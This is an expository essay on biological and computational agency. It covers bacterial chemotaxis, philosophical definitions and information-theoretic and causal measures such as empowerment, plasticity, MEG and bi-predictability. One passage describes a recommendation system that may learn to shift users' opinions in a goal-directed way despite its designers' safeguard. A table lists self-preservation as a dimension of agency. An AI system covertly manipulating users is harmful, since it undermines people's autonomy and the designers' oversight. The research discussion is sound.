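The receptors control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then makes the flagella more likely to turn clockwise. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, and within a fraction of a second the cell tumbles less.

While the attractant is still there, the cell's tumbling rate returns to its earlier level within seconds to minutes, a process called adaptation. Without it, a cell in a uniformly rich solution would hardly ever tumble and could not respond to any further rise in attractant. Two more enzymes produce adaptation. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes the tags.

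In a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate r, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If m is the number of methyl groups, A the receptor activity and b the rate of removal per unit of activity, then

dm/dt = r − bA = b(A₀ − A), where A₀ = r/b.

Methylation stops changing only when A equals A₀, whatever the concentration of attractant. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that this is integral control. The methyl groups store a running total of the error, as the thermostat's controller does.

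| Part of the loop | Thermostat with integral action | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | Temperature at the sensor | Receptor activity, which sets the tumbling rate |
| Set point | 21 °C, chosen by a person | The activity at which CheR and CheB balance |
| Disturbance | A change in the weather | A change in attractant concentration |
| Running total of the error | A number in the controller | Methyl groups on the receptors |

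Integral control also explains why adaptation is robust, meaning that it stays precise when protein levels change. Extra CheR raises the set point, so the cell tumbles more often, but it still returns to that new rate after a disturbance. Experiments by Barkai, Leibler and their colleagues confirmed that adaptation stays precise despite large changes in protein levels. Yi and colleagues argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control. Real cells only approximate the model. They adapt more precisely to aspartate than to serine, another amino acid, and each receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups, which limits the integrator as maximum power limits a heater. Still, bacteria respond to attractants over five orders of magnitude of concentration, according to *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a university lecture.

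Powers's test shows which variable this loop controls. If we add aspartate to the whole dish, the tumbling rate falls and then recovers, even though the aspartate concentration stays high. The cell therefore holds its receptor activity steady and has no set point for food.

Chemotaxis depends on a weakness of integral control. Like the thermostat with a single integrator, the bacterium cannot fully cancel a steady change, in its case a rise in attractant. If methylation must rise at a rate s to keep up, then b(A₀ − A) = s, so the activity stays s/b below its set point while the cell climbs the gradient. A second integrator would remove this error, but the lower activity suppresses tumbling and so prolongs runs toward food. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the same loop as a differentiator, which responds to rates of change, combined with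 a filter that smooths out fast fluctuations. More CheR makes the cell adapt faster, but the filter then lets more noise through.

Chemotaxis scores low on the measures from the earlier sections. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor for it, but they all act through CheY, which affects only the chance of a tumble. Its memory covers a few seconds. The whole cell has greater breadth, since it also regulates its acidity, its salt content and the enzymes it uses to digest different sugars. However, the usual argument for calling a bacterium an agent does not depend on how many variables it regulates.

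### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out this argument in full in *Defining Agency* (2009). They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchange with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result. A system must meet three conditions to count as an agent.

Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer are one system, a "workplace", only because we use them that way. Similarly, we decide whether a thermostat includes the heater. A bacterium produces the membrane that encloses it, and the reactions inside would mostly stop without that membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer's own boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, some systems must define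 themselves, but not every agent has to, because a person who is already an individual could draw the thermostat's boundary.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simple tests for this. Supplying the energy is not necessary, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Statistical influence does not settle the matter either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent. They ask instead whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In symbols,

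dS/dt = F(S, E; Q), dE/dt = G(S, E; Q), Δp = H(S),

where S is the state of the system, E that of the environment, and Q the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third adds the asymmetry: at certain times, the system's own state changes some of those conditions, p. The diver does this by jumping, and the bacterium by reversing its flagella. A thermostat arguably does it too when it switches on the heater, if we grant that it is an individual.

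Normativity requires a system to regulate its interactions by its own norms. A system can fail to meet a norm, as when a bacterium fails to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A norm is the system's own if it comes from what the system needs to continue existing. A thermostat's 21 °C setting is a norm of the people in the room, because they are worse off when the room stays at 5 °C and the thermostat is not. Finding food is the bacterium's own norm, because a starving bacterium can no longer replace its parts and falls apart.

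The paper's own examples show how the conditions separate.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

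*E. coli* fits the last case only in part, because much of its chemotaxis does not depend on its metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the cells swim toward some chemicals that they cannot use as food. Their receptors generally respond to the shape of a molecule, though one of the five kinds, Aer, responds to the cell's energy supply. The loop that Yi and colleagues analysed fits the case less well. Its set point depends on the balance between two enzymes, and it helps the cell survive only because attractants usually indicate food.

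### Agency as internal control

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea credit the bacterium with agency without requiring it to maintain itself. They start from the view that something larger and external, which they call a field, guides every goal-directed thing. Polarised light in the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile, and a gradient of food guides a bacterium. Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

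On this account, a system's agency is the share of its guidance that comes from inside it. If a current carries a swimmer out to sea, the swimmer has little agency over that movement. A swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children has more, because the want guiding the movement is a state of the swimmer's own brain. The degree of agency depends roughly on how many layers of structure within the system direct one another, and on how many such hierarchies run side by side. A rock has almost none, a bacterium a few, a beetle more and a human a great many. Babcock and McShea see no reason to restrict agency to living things. A hurricane has some, because its rotation as a whole directs the eye and the surrounding wall of cloud.

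Babcock and McShea accept the surprising consequence that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because outside it nothing external directs where the cell goes. The cell is then "fully agential, but it ultimately starves". Likewise, a beetle gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes, although it can no longer find its way. They argue that agency, like many biological traits, is most useful in moderation.

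This ranking conflicts with any measure based on successful feedback because of how they define control. They say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. This definition measures influence, so the weather controls the temperature of an unheated house even though the weather has no target and corrects no errors. Like a count of variables, a count of internal layers depends on how finely we divide the system. And since some parts of a thermostat direct others, the thermostat also seems to have a little agency under this account, so the account does not support a sharp line between the thermostat and the bacterium.

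### Rebuilding the controller

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) ask how a system that produces itself can extend through time. A cell depends on structures that channel its chemistry, such as enzymes and membranes. These structures act, decay and are rebuilt at different speeds. In *E. coli*, a tumble takes a tenth of a second and methylation takes seconds to minutes. Even a fast-growing cell needs about twenty minutes to double its stock of proteins, including the CheR and CheB that run the loop. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a system can produce itself only through a sequence of steps in which the structures made at one step carry out production at another.

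They distinguish four conditions that other writers often merge:

- autonomy: the system regenerates the structures on which it depends, using matter from outside
- goal-directedness: its activity favours its own survival
- agency: it adjusts its exchange with the environment in anticipation of possible futures
- open-endedness: it can remake what it senses, how it acts and the norms by which it succeeds or fails

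They describe these conditions as partially ordered, so two systems may each meet a condition that the other doesn't. This is more like comparing agency profiles than ranking systems on a single scale.

The requirement of anticipation makes the bacterium a borderline case. Prolonging a run helps only if the concentration keeps rising, so chemotaxis amounts to a forecast from a few seconds of data. But nothing in the control loop compares possible futures. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the similar behaviour of an amoeba as non-predictive. López-Díaz and Gershenson list the 2009 definition among accounts that identify agency with self-stabilisation, and they object that stability alone would make agents of flames, hurricanes and thermostats. That objection does not count against the 2009 definition as a whole, because the definition also requires a system to have its own norms, which excludes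 the thermostat.

This emphasis on rebuilding also makes duration harder to measure. A thermostat may hold a room at 21 °C for twenty years, but its parts wear out and somebody else has to replace them. A bacterium replaces its own parts, but as an individual it may last less than an hour before it divides. If we count the line of descendants as one system, the same regulation has continued for billions of years.

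### The case against biological agency

Natural selection may already explain everything that self-maintenance is supposed to explain. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argued that biologists do not need the concept of agency for organisms without complex nervous systems. They mainly dispute the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. They criticize self-maintenance less strongly, accepting that a cell's parts depend on one another but saying that biologists can describe this dependence without mentioning agency.

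They argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. Animals move toward death from every starting point and despite every disturbance, and they also tend to stay close to the ground, but neither is their goal. We can use natural selection to test whether an outcome is a goal, by asking whether it helped the organism's ancestors to survive and reproduce. These examples are a serious problem for accounts that require only persistence and plasticity. They are less of a problem for accounts based on an organism's own norms, because death is plainly not something an organism needs to continue existing.

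A second example is harder to explain with own norms. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so intensely that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. This behaviour fails by the standard of continued existence, but selection explains it because the males that do it leave more offspring. Similarly, some *E. coli* cells burst and release toxins that kill competing strains. A defender of own norms could extend the standard from the individual to its lineage, but would then be relying on reproduction, which is what selection acts on.

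DiFrisco and Gawne also discuss insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shiny surface for water. Selection shaped this response when shiny surfaces were nearly always water. An *E. coli* cell swimming toward a useless chemical is a similar case. If the cell has norms of its own, it is failing by them, but its receptors and their evolutionary history explain why it swims there, rather than those norms.

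The science writer Philip Ball replied in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that the critique confuses a phenomenon with a theory. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis just because light absorption and electron transfer explain it. He argues that selection gave organisms the capacity to pursue goals but does not explain how that capacity works, just as the usefulness of hunger does not explain how hunger arises in the brain. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work was among the critique's main targets, told Quanta Magazine in *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that she and her colleagues regard agency as a physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention.

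Ball is right that selection and mechanism answer different questions. But DiFrisco and Gawne rely on both, and together they leave little of chemotaxis unexplained. The remaining dispute is whether grouping bacteria, hares and people under one concept helps research. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) see a modest role for the concept, because explanations by goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses, though they risk leaving things out. Quanta Magazine reports that no theory of agency yet supports a research programme. The philosopher Henry Potter told the magazine that the main way forward was to develop empirical indicators for different dimensions of agency.

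Self-maintenance means that the control loop's existence depends on its success, which a diagram of the loop omits. If we cut off a thermostat's power for a year and then restore it, it works as before. A bacterium that starves for long enough breaks down, and later food cannot revive it. Selection explains why *E. coli* inherited its chemotaxis loop, while self-maintenance explains how a particular cell still has one an hour later. A cell could also maintain itself without a history of selection. If chemists assembled one from scratch, it would have no ancestors for selection to have acted on, but it could still feed, repair itself and fail. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell in this way.

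### Machines that maintain themselves

The 2009 definition does not require a system to be alive, as Tomczyk also points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. A machine could therefore qualify, but it would have to do more than protect itself. Suppose a thermostat's electronics fail permanently below 5 °C, and it runs the heater to keep them above that temperature. Its survival then depends on successful regulation, which gives it something close to a norm of its own. It still fails the individuality condition, because it makes none of its parts and cannot repair them.

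A factory that gathered its own materials and energy, rebuilt all its machinery, including its controllers, and adjusted its activity to keep doing so would have a much stronger claim to agency. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) consider such an outcome unlikely. They trace agency to the history of life, in which organisms had to find food, avoid predators and make their own components, and they hold that any agency a machine appears to have reflects that of its makers. But human origin cannot be enough to disqualify a system. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute chemically synthesised a genome and transplanted it into a bacterial cell, and the resulting cells grew and divided like any others.

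Simulated systems are harder to judge. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* looks for agency in cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change state according to fixed local rules. It defines individuality as a pattern's ability to preserve and propagate some unity in space and time, and self-maintenance as its ability to change its interactions to stay intact. A moving pattern on a grid can meet both definitions, and it can break up if it fails to avoid an obstacle. But the computer applies the rules to every cell whether or not the pattern survives, so the pattern, unlike a bacterium, does not have to obtain energy or rebuild the machinery that runs it.

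## A simulated mouse in a grid: measures that can be computed

A simulation's rules are fully known, unlike a living bacterium's, because a programmer wrote them. We can therefore calculate exactly how much a simulated system can change and how well a goal explains what it does. Several groups have illustrated measures of agency with a mouse, or something like it, on a grid of square cells. At each step, our mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. It senses its own position, and its moves always work unless the floor is icy.

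### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry into what it later senses. The idea is to treat the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line, with the system's actions at one end and its sensors at the other. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write the 2005 definition as

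Eₙ = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Oₙ),

where A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions, Oₙ is the observation after the last of them, and I is the information that the observation gives about the sequence. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the system could choose its sequences. A mouse that always does the same thing sends no information, because its final position could not have been different.

On a dry floor, each sequence leads to exactly one cell. The mouse sends the most information if it is equally likely to end up in each cell within reach, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those cells. In one step it can reach 5 cells, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells (3.70 bits), because some, such as up-left and left-up, end in the same cell. In five steps the mouse can reach 61 cells (5.93 bits).

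Walls reduce empowerment. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes the usual convention, in which a mouse that runs into a wall stays where it is. Its action sequences therefore lead to fewer different cells.

| Steps | Open floor | Beside a wall | In a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
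| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 36 cells, 5.17 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |

Ice also reduces it. In a corridor where the mouse can only go left or right, its choice carries one bit if the floor is dry. If the floor is icy and the mouse slips in the opposite direction one time in four, the choice carries only 0.19 bits, because finding the mouse on the right is weak evidence that it chose to go right.

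Empowerment also depends on what the mouse senses. If it can tell which column it is in but not which row, it can distinguish only 11 outcomes after five steps, and its empowerment on the open floor falls from 5.93 to 3.46 bits. Extra senses can raise it. *Empowerment* (2013) describes a similar grid with a box in the middle. An agent that can push the box but senses only its own position has the same empowerment everywhere, while one that also senses the box has more when it is nearby. If our mouse is just to the left of such a box, two steps lead to 13 positions of the mouse but 16 combinations of mouse and box positions. Sensing the box therefore raises its empowerment from 3.70 to 4 bits, even though it can push the box in either case.

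Empowerment therefore combines breadth of sensing and breadth of action in one number. An action counts only if the system can sense its effect, and a sensor counts only if the system's actions can change its reading. This avoids double counting, as Touchette and Lloyd's bound does for sensing. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes work in which each sensor carried a penalty. Some sensors reliably disappeared, while others added enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty. However, we can't tell from a single number whether a low score comes from poor senses or weak actions.

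Empowerment measures what a system could do, not what it does or pursues. A dozing mouse has the same empowerment as one about to run from the same cell. If a mouse walks from the open floor to some cheese in the corner, its five-step empowerment falls from 5.93 to 4.39 bits, even though it now has the cheese. A heater with four settings, each leading to a different room temperature, has an empowerment of two bits whether a thermostat controls the dial or a child turns it idly. Powers's test would distinguish the thermostat from the child.

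Programmers can also make empowerment itself the goal. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, one simulated agent always moves to where its empowerment will be highest, looking five steps ahead so that it can take other rooms into account. Even this agent uses the probabilities in the formula only to work out how much it could affect, and does not act on them.

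### Plasticity

A music box affects what people in a room hear, but nothing in the room affects what it plays. Empowerment does not reveal this, because it measures influence in one direction only, from actions to observations. Abel and colleagues define a matching quantity for the other direction. They call it plasticity, the influence of a system's observations on its actions. Over n steps,

plasticity = max Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁),

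where each term is the information that the observations so far give about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already reveal. The maximum is over whichever environments the observer wants to consider. If somebody tosses a coin to put cheese on the left or the right, and the mouse smells it and goes that way, its plasticity is one bit. A mouse that runs the same route whatever it senses has none.

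Since the mouse's observations are the grid's outputs, the mouse's plasticity equals the grid's empowerment, and the mouse's empowerment equals the grid's plasticity. Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob, who observe only each other's actions. If Alice has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, which gives her more empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to.

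They also proved that a system cannot maximise both quantities at once. The information that actions share with observations divides exactly into the part that flows from actions to observations and the part that flows back. The total cannot exceed what either sequence can hold, so over the same n steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log₂ a, log₂ o),

where a is the number of possible actions at each step and o the number of possible observations. Empowerment here means the influence that a particular system exerts by acting as it does, not the most it could exert by acting differently.

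Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light is random. The lever works more reliably in each successive room, until in the last room it controls the light. In a simplified version, the lever has two positions and the mouse sets it once per step. The light is either on or off, so empowerment and plasticity can add up to at most one bit per step.

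In the first room, a mouse that sets the lever to match the last light it saw has one bit of plasticity per step and no empowerment. In the last room, a mouse that sets the lever at random has one bit of empowerment and no plasticity, because the light only repeats what the mouse has just done. In the room halfway between them, the light follows the lever half the time and is random otherwise, so it matches the lever three times in four. The mouse can then have at most 0.19 bits of empowerment, and if it reaches that maximum, it can have at most 0.81 bits of plasticity. The limit applies within one stretch of time, so a mouse can still watch the lights for a while and then control them.

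Under this definition, every system in a world without randomness has zero plasticity. Its own past actions already determine everything it observes, so the observations add no information. On our dry grid, even a mouse that looks for walls and turns away from them would score zero. Abel and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such a world could not have turned out differently, so the mouse has nothing to adapt to. They add that a measure based on the system's memory would avoid the result, because a mouse that has forgotten some of what it saw can't predict everything it will see.

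They also speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. But since each side's empowerment is the other's plasticity, the grid passes this test whenever the mouse does, and a room passes whenever its thermostat does. The test can show that two systems influence each other, but not which one is the agent.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by experiment. It defines them as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

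In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, where the second term covers slips to the left when the cheese is there. If it chooses left, it succeeds 30% of the time. An experimenter can change how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on the right, or both.

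| Moves go the chosen way | Cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that makes the better choice in all four conditions is responding to the consequences of its choices. The experimenter has to keep each change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, then record which way the mouse goes once its behaviour has settled.

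Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter moves the mouse at random, regardless of what it chose, the mouse stops responding to changes in where the cheese is. It was therefore adapting its choice because of what the choice could achieve. An algorithm by Kenton and colleagues uses such results to label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal. They proved that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including the unrealistic one that agents, such as the mouse, always choose the best option available.

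Whether a simple regulator passes the test depends on whether we include the process that made it. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat fails because it will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. A bacterium probably fails. If more CheY suppressed tumbling instead of causing it, the cell would swim away from food and could not learn to do otherwise, although its descendants might evolve a remedy. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, also fail once training has ended, because their rule no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent in that case.

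The causal test therefore requires something that neither breadth nor duration provides. A thermostat that learned by trial and error which way its switch works would pass, even though it has the same single sensor and heater as a thermostat that fails.

The test can also find influence that nobody intended. A company might try to stop a recommendation system from shifting people's opinions by rewarding it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. But if the company bases that model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. By the causal test, the system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues concluded this from a diagram of the system, not from an experiment on a real one. They also found that the algorithm gets some cases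 wrong, such as when it treats a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent.

A system either passes or fails the test, but some systems adapt better than others. In the post *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues derive eight dimensions of agency from the same approach.

| Dimension | What it means for the mouse |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | How many moves it can choose from |
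| Influence | How much its moves change, which channel capacity can measure |
| Speed of adaptation | How many trials it needs to change direction after the ice changes |
| Effectiveness of adaptation | How much cheese it still loses because of the change |
| Robustness | Which changes in the world it can adapt to, such as ice or new walls |
| Retargetability | Which changes of goal it can adapt to, such as water instead of cheese |
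| Coherence | How far its different decisions serve the same goal |
| Self-preservation | Whether it acts to stay able to pursue its goal |

MacDermott and colleagues add two more dimensions, separation from the environment and the amount of information a system perceives. Degrees of freedom and perception correspond roughly to breadth of action and breadth of sensing. Coherence is closest to duration. For instance, governments can pursue a construction project for decades, while early language-model agents such as AutoGPT soon strayed from their tasks. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is more coherent than a person but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

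### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test for goals into a graded measure. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, an observer first writes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer then works out how systems with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each average score that is achievable, the model is the policy that achieves this average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it contains no further assumptions. MEG is the accuracy of the best of these models, compared with guessing:

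MEG(π) = max E[ Σ (log π*(D | s) − log (1/k)) ],

where π is the system's actual policy, π* is one of the model policies, D is a decision, s is what the system knows when it decides, and k is the number of options. E is the average over the situations that the system meets and the choices it makes there, and the sum is over all its decisions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80%. The average base-2 logarithm of the probabilities this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.72, compared with −1 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores one bit, and one that always goes left scores zero. The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19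 and 0.69 instead of 0.28 and 1.

On our larger grid, the mouse has five options and can score up to 2.32 bits per decision, but only when a single move is best. Suppose the cheese is one cell up and one cell to the right, and the mouse has exactly two steps to reach it. It can start by going up or right, and the goal doesn't help us predict which, so a mouse that reaches the cheese scores only 1.32 bits for its first step. Only one move then reaches the cheese, so the second step scores the full 2.32 bits. MEG adds up the scores from each decision, so unless we divide by the number of decisions, it reflects how long the mouse pursues cheese as well as how consistently.

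MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. With an older method, the mouse would appear more goal-directed if we counted cheese as +2 instead of +1. They also proved that MEG is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the goal predicts both behaviors perfectly. They point out that anyone who wants to distinguish the two can give the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than chance.

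*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives algorithms for computing maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, and tests them in small experiments. An accompanying public program handles problems small enough to list every state. The measure works without a known goal if the observer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and takes the best predictor among them. The score then depends heavily on the candidates chosen. If one candidate rewards staying in one cell, a mouse that never moves gets the maximum score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the definition has conceptual and technical problems and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It proposes instead to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

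Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had earlier compared descriptions of a system that include goals with descriptions that don't, in *Agents and Devices*. They described a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by what it optimises. They then used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities given evidence, to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They illustrated the method with the path of an object in a small grid world.

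Suppose we initially think the mouse in the corridor is equally likely to be an agent that wants the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time, or a device that picks a direction at random. In ten trials, it goes toward the cheese eight times. This record is 6.9 times as probable if the mouse is the agent, so the probability that it is one rises from 50% to 87%. Since 6.9 is about 2 to the power of 2.8, the ten decisions give 2.8 bits of evidence, or 0.28 bits each. MEG is this average evidence per decision for the goal over random behaviour.

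But random behaviour is easy to rule out. "Go toward the smell" is also a device description, and it predicts the mouse's moves as well as the goal does. In the corridor, neither description is much shorter than the other, so there is little reason to prefer one. Kenton and colleagues make a similar objection about all settings with few possible behaviours. The difference is larger in a maze, where listing one of five moves for each of 61 cells takes 142 bits, unless the walls allow a shorter rule. Naming one of the 61 cells as the goal takes 5.93 bits, plus the length of a route-finding method that is the same for every goal. If we treat simpler descriptions as more probable in advance, as Orseau and colleagues do for goals, we will probably favour the agent description.

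Even so, the comparison covers only what the system actually did. Kenton and colleagues object that it may therefore classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, since the rock's behaviour happens to be the best way to stop the water. Only an experiment that changes the pipe would show that the rock does not adapt.

### The measure P

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, do without goals altogether. They measure how well a system's states and actions predict what comes next, relative to how varied all of these are. Their measure, bi-predictability or P, is

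P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

where S is the state before an action, A the action, S′ the state after it, and H the entropy of each. They claim three bounds: P can reach 1 in quantum systems, cannot exceed 1/2 in any other system, and is lower still once a system chooses its actions.

The bound of 1/2 holds because the information S and A give about S′ cannot exceed H(S′) or the joint entropy of S and A, which is at most H(S) + H(A). The smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum. The quantum bound is higher because two entangled particles can have one bit of entropy each but none as a pair. They then share two bits out of a total of two, so P = 1.

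The claim about agency is weaker than it appears. Hafez and colleagues accept that the limit for systems with actions is also 1/2 in principle, but say such systems cannot reach it in practice. Our mouse reaches it if it always starts in the same cell of the open floor and picks one of its five moves at random. H(S) is then zero, H(A) and H(S′) are both 2.32 bits, and the move fully determines the next cell, so P is 2.32/4.64, or exactly 1/2.

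By their definition, however, this mouse is not an agent. They set three conditions for agency:

- choice: the state does not fully determine the action
- effect: the action helps to predict the next state, beyond what the current state already reveals
- predictive asymmetry: the uncertainty about S′ given S and A differs from the uncertainty about S and A given S′

The mouse meets the first two conditions but not the third, because both uncertainties are zero. Any system that meets the third condition has some uncertainty in at least one direction, so P is below 1/2. The tighter upper limit on P for agents therefore follows from the definition of agency and is not a separate discovery about systems that choose.

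The third condition also adds little to the first. The difference between the two uncertainties always equals H(S′) − H(S, A). In a long recording, the state after one step is the state before the next, so S and S′ have almost the same entropy. The difference is then −H(A | S), the negative of the amount of choice, so any system that meets the first condition also meets the third. The difference is zero for a system without actions, however the system moves.

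The conditions give odd results for the mouse. A mouse that wanders at random around a room of 64 cells meets all three, with P = 6/(6 + 2.32 + 6) = 0.42. A mouse that always takes the one best step toward a fixed piece of cheese fails the first, because its position determines its move. Dung, by contrast, does not count random movement as agency.

Hafez and colleagues tested P on three kinds of system. The first was a double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another and moves chaotically. In 600 simulations, P averaged between 0.47 and 0.48 and the asymmetry was close to zero. The high P fits the theory, since the pendulum's full state almost determines what it does next. The asymmetry should be close to zero in any long recording without actions, by the arithmetic above, so this result is not evidence about agency.

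The second was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They evaluated 21 controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning, and found an average P of 0.33 and an asymmetry of −0.56. They then disturbed the runners, for example by adding noise to their sensors or raising gravity by 10%. An alarm based on P and three related signals detected 89% of the disturbances, while an alarm based on falling rewards detected 44%. The four-signal alarm was also faster, with a median delay of 42 measurement windows against 184. However, any one of its signals could trigger it, so it had more chances to go off, including by accident. An alarm based on P alone took 74 windows, which was still much faster than the reward alarm.

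P depends on how finely an observer records the system. HalfCheetah has 40 continuous variables per step, counting its state, action and next state. Hafez and colleagues sorted each variable into three ranges and found that using four made the entropy estimates unreliable. Since P has H(A) in its denominator, recording actions in more detail can lower P even when the runner behaves the same way.

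In the third test, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, talked with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which played teachers. Hafez and colleagues took S to be the conversation so far, A the small model's reply and S′ the teacher's next message. P correlated with a standard measure of similarity between messages in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's quality ratings in only 15. P also changed in response to every type of disruption they introduced: contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks.

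They calculated these values from how often each token, a word or piece of a word, occurred in the messages. Token counts ignore word order, and a change of topic brings in new vocabulary, so P may have measured shared vocabulary here rather than how much a reply influenced the teacher. Hafez and colleagues concluded that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. In their view, intelligence requires a system to monitor its own P and change what it senses and does when P deteriorates. The group that proposed the measure ran all three tests, and three of its five members work for a company, Semarx Research. Independent tests would be most valuable for the dialogue results, because other ways of estimating the information could give different values.

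### From the grid to language models

Most of these measures are much harder to compute outside a grid. Our mouse has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, and no one can check what each would lead to. Even for simpler systems, researchers often have to approximate empowerment, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021).

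| Measure | What an observer must know | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | What each sequence of actions leads to, how reliably, and what the system will sense | A method for estimating a related quantity from recorded text |
| Plasticity | How the system responds in each environment under consideration | None by Abel and colleagues, who leave efficient estimation to future work |
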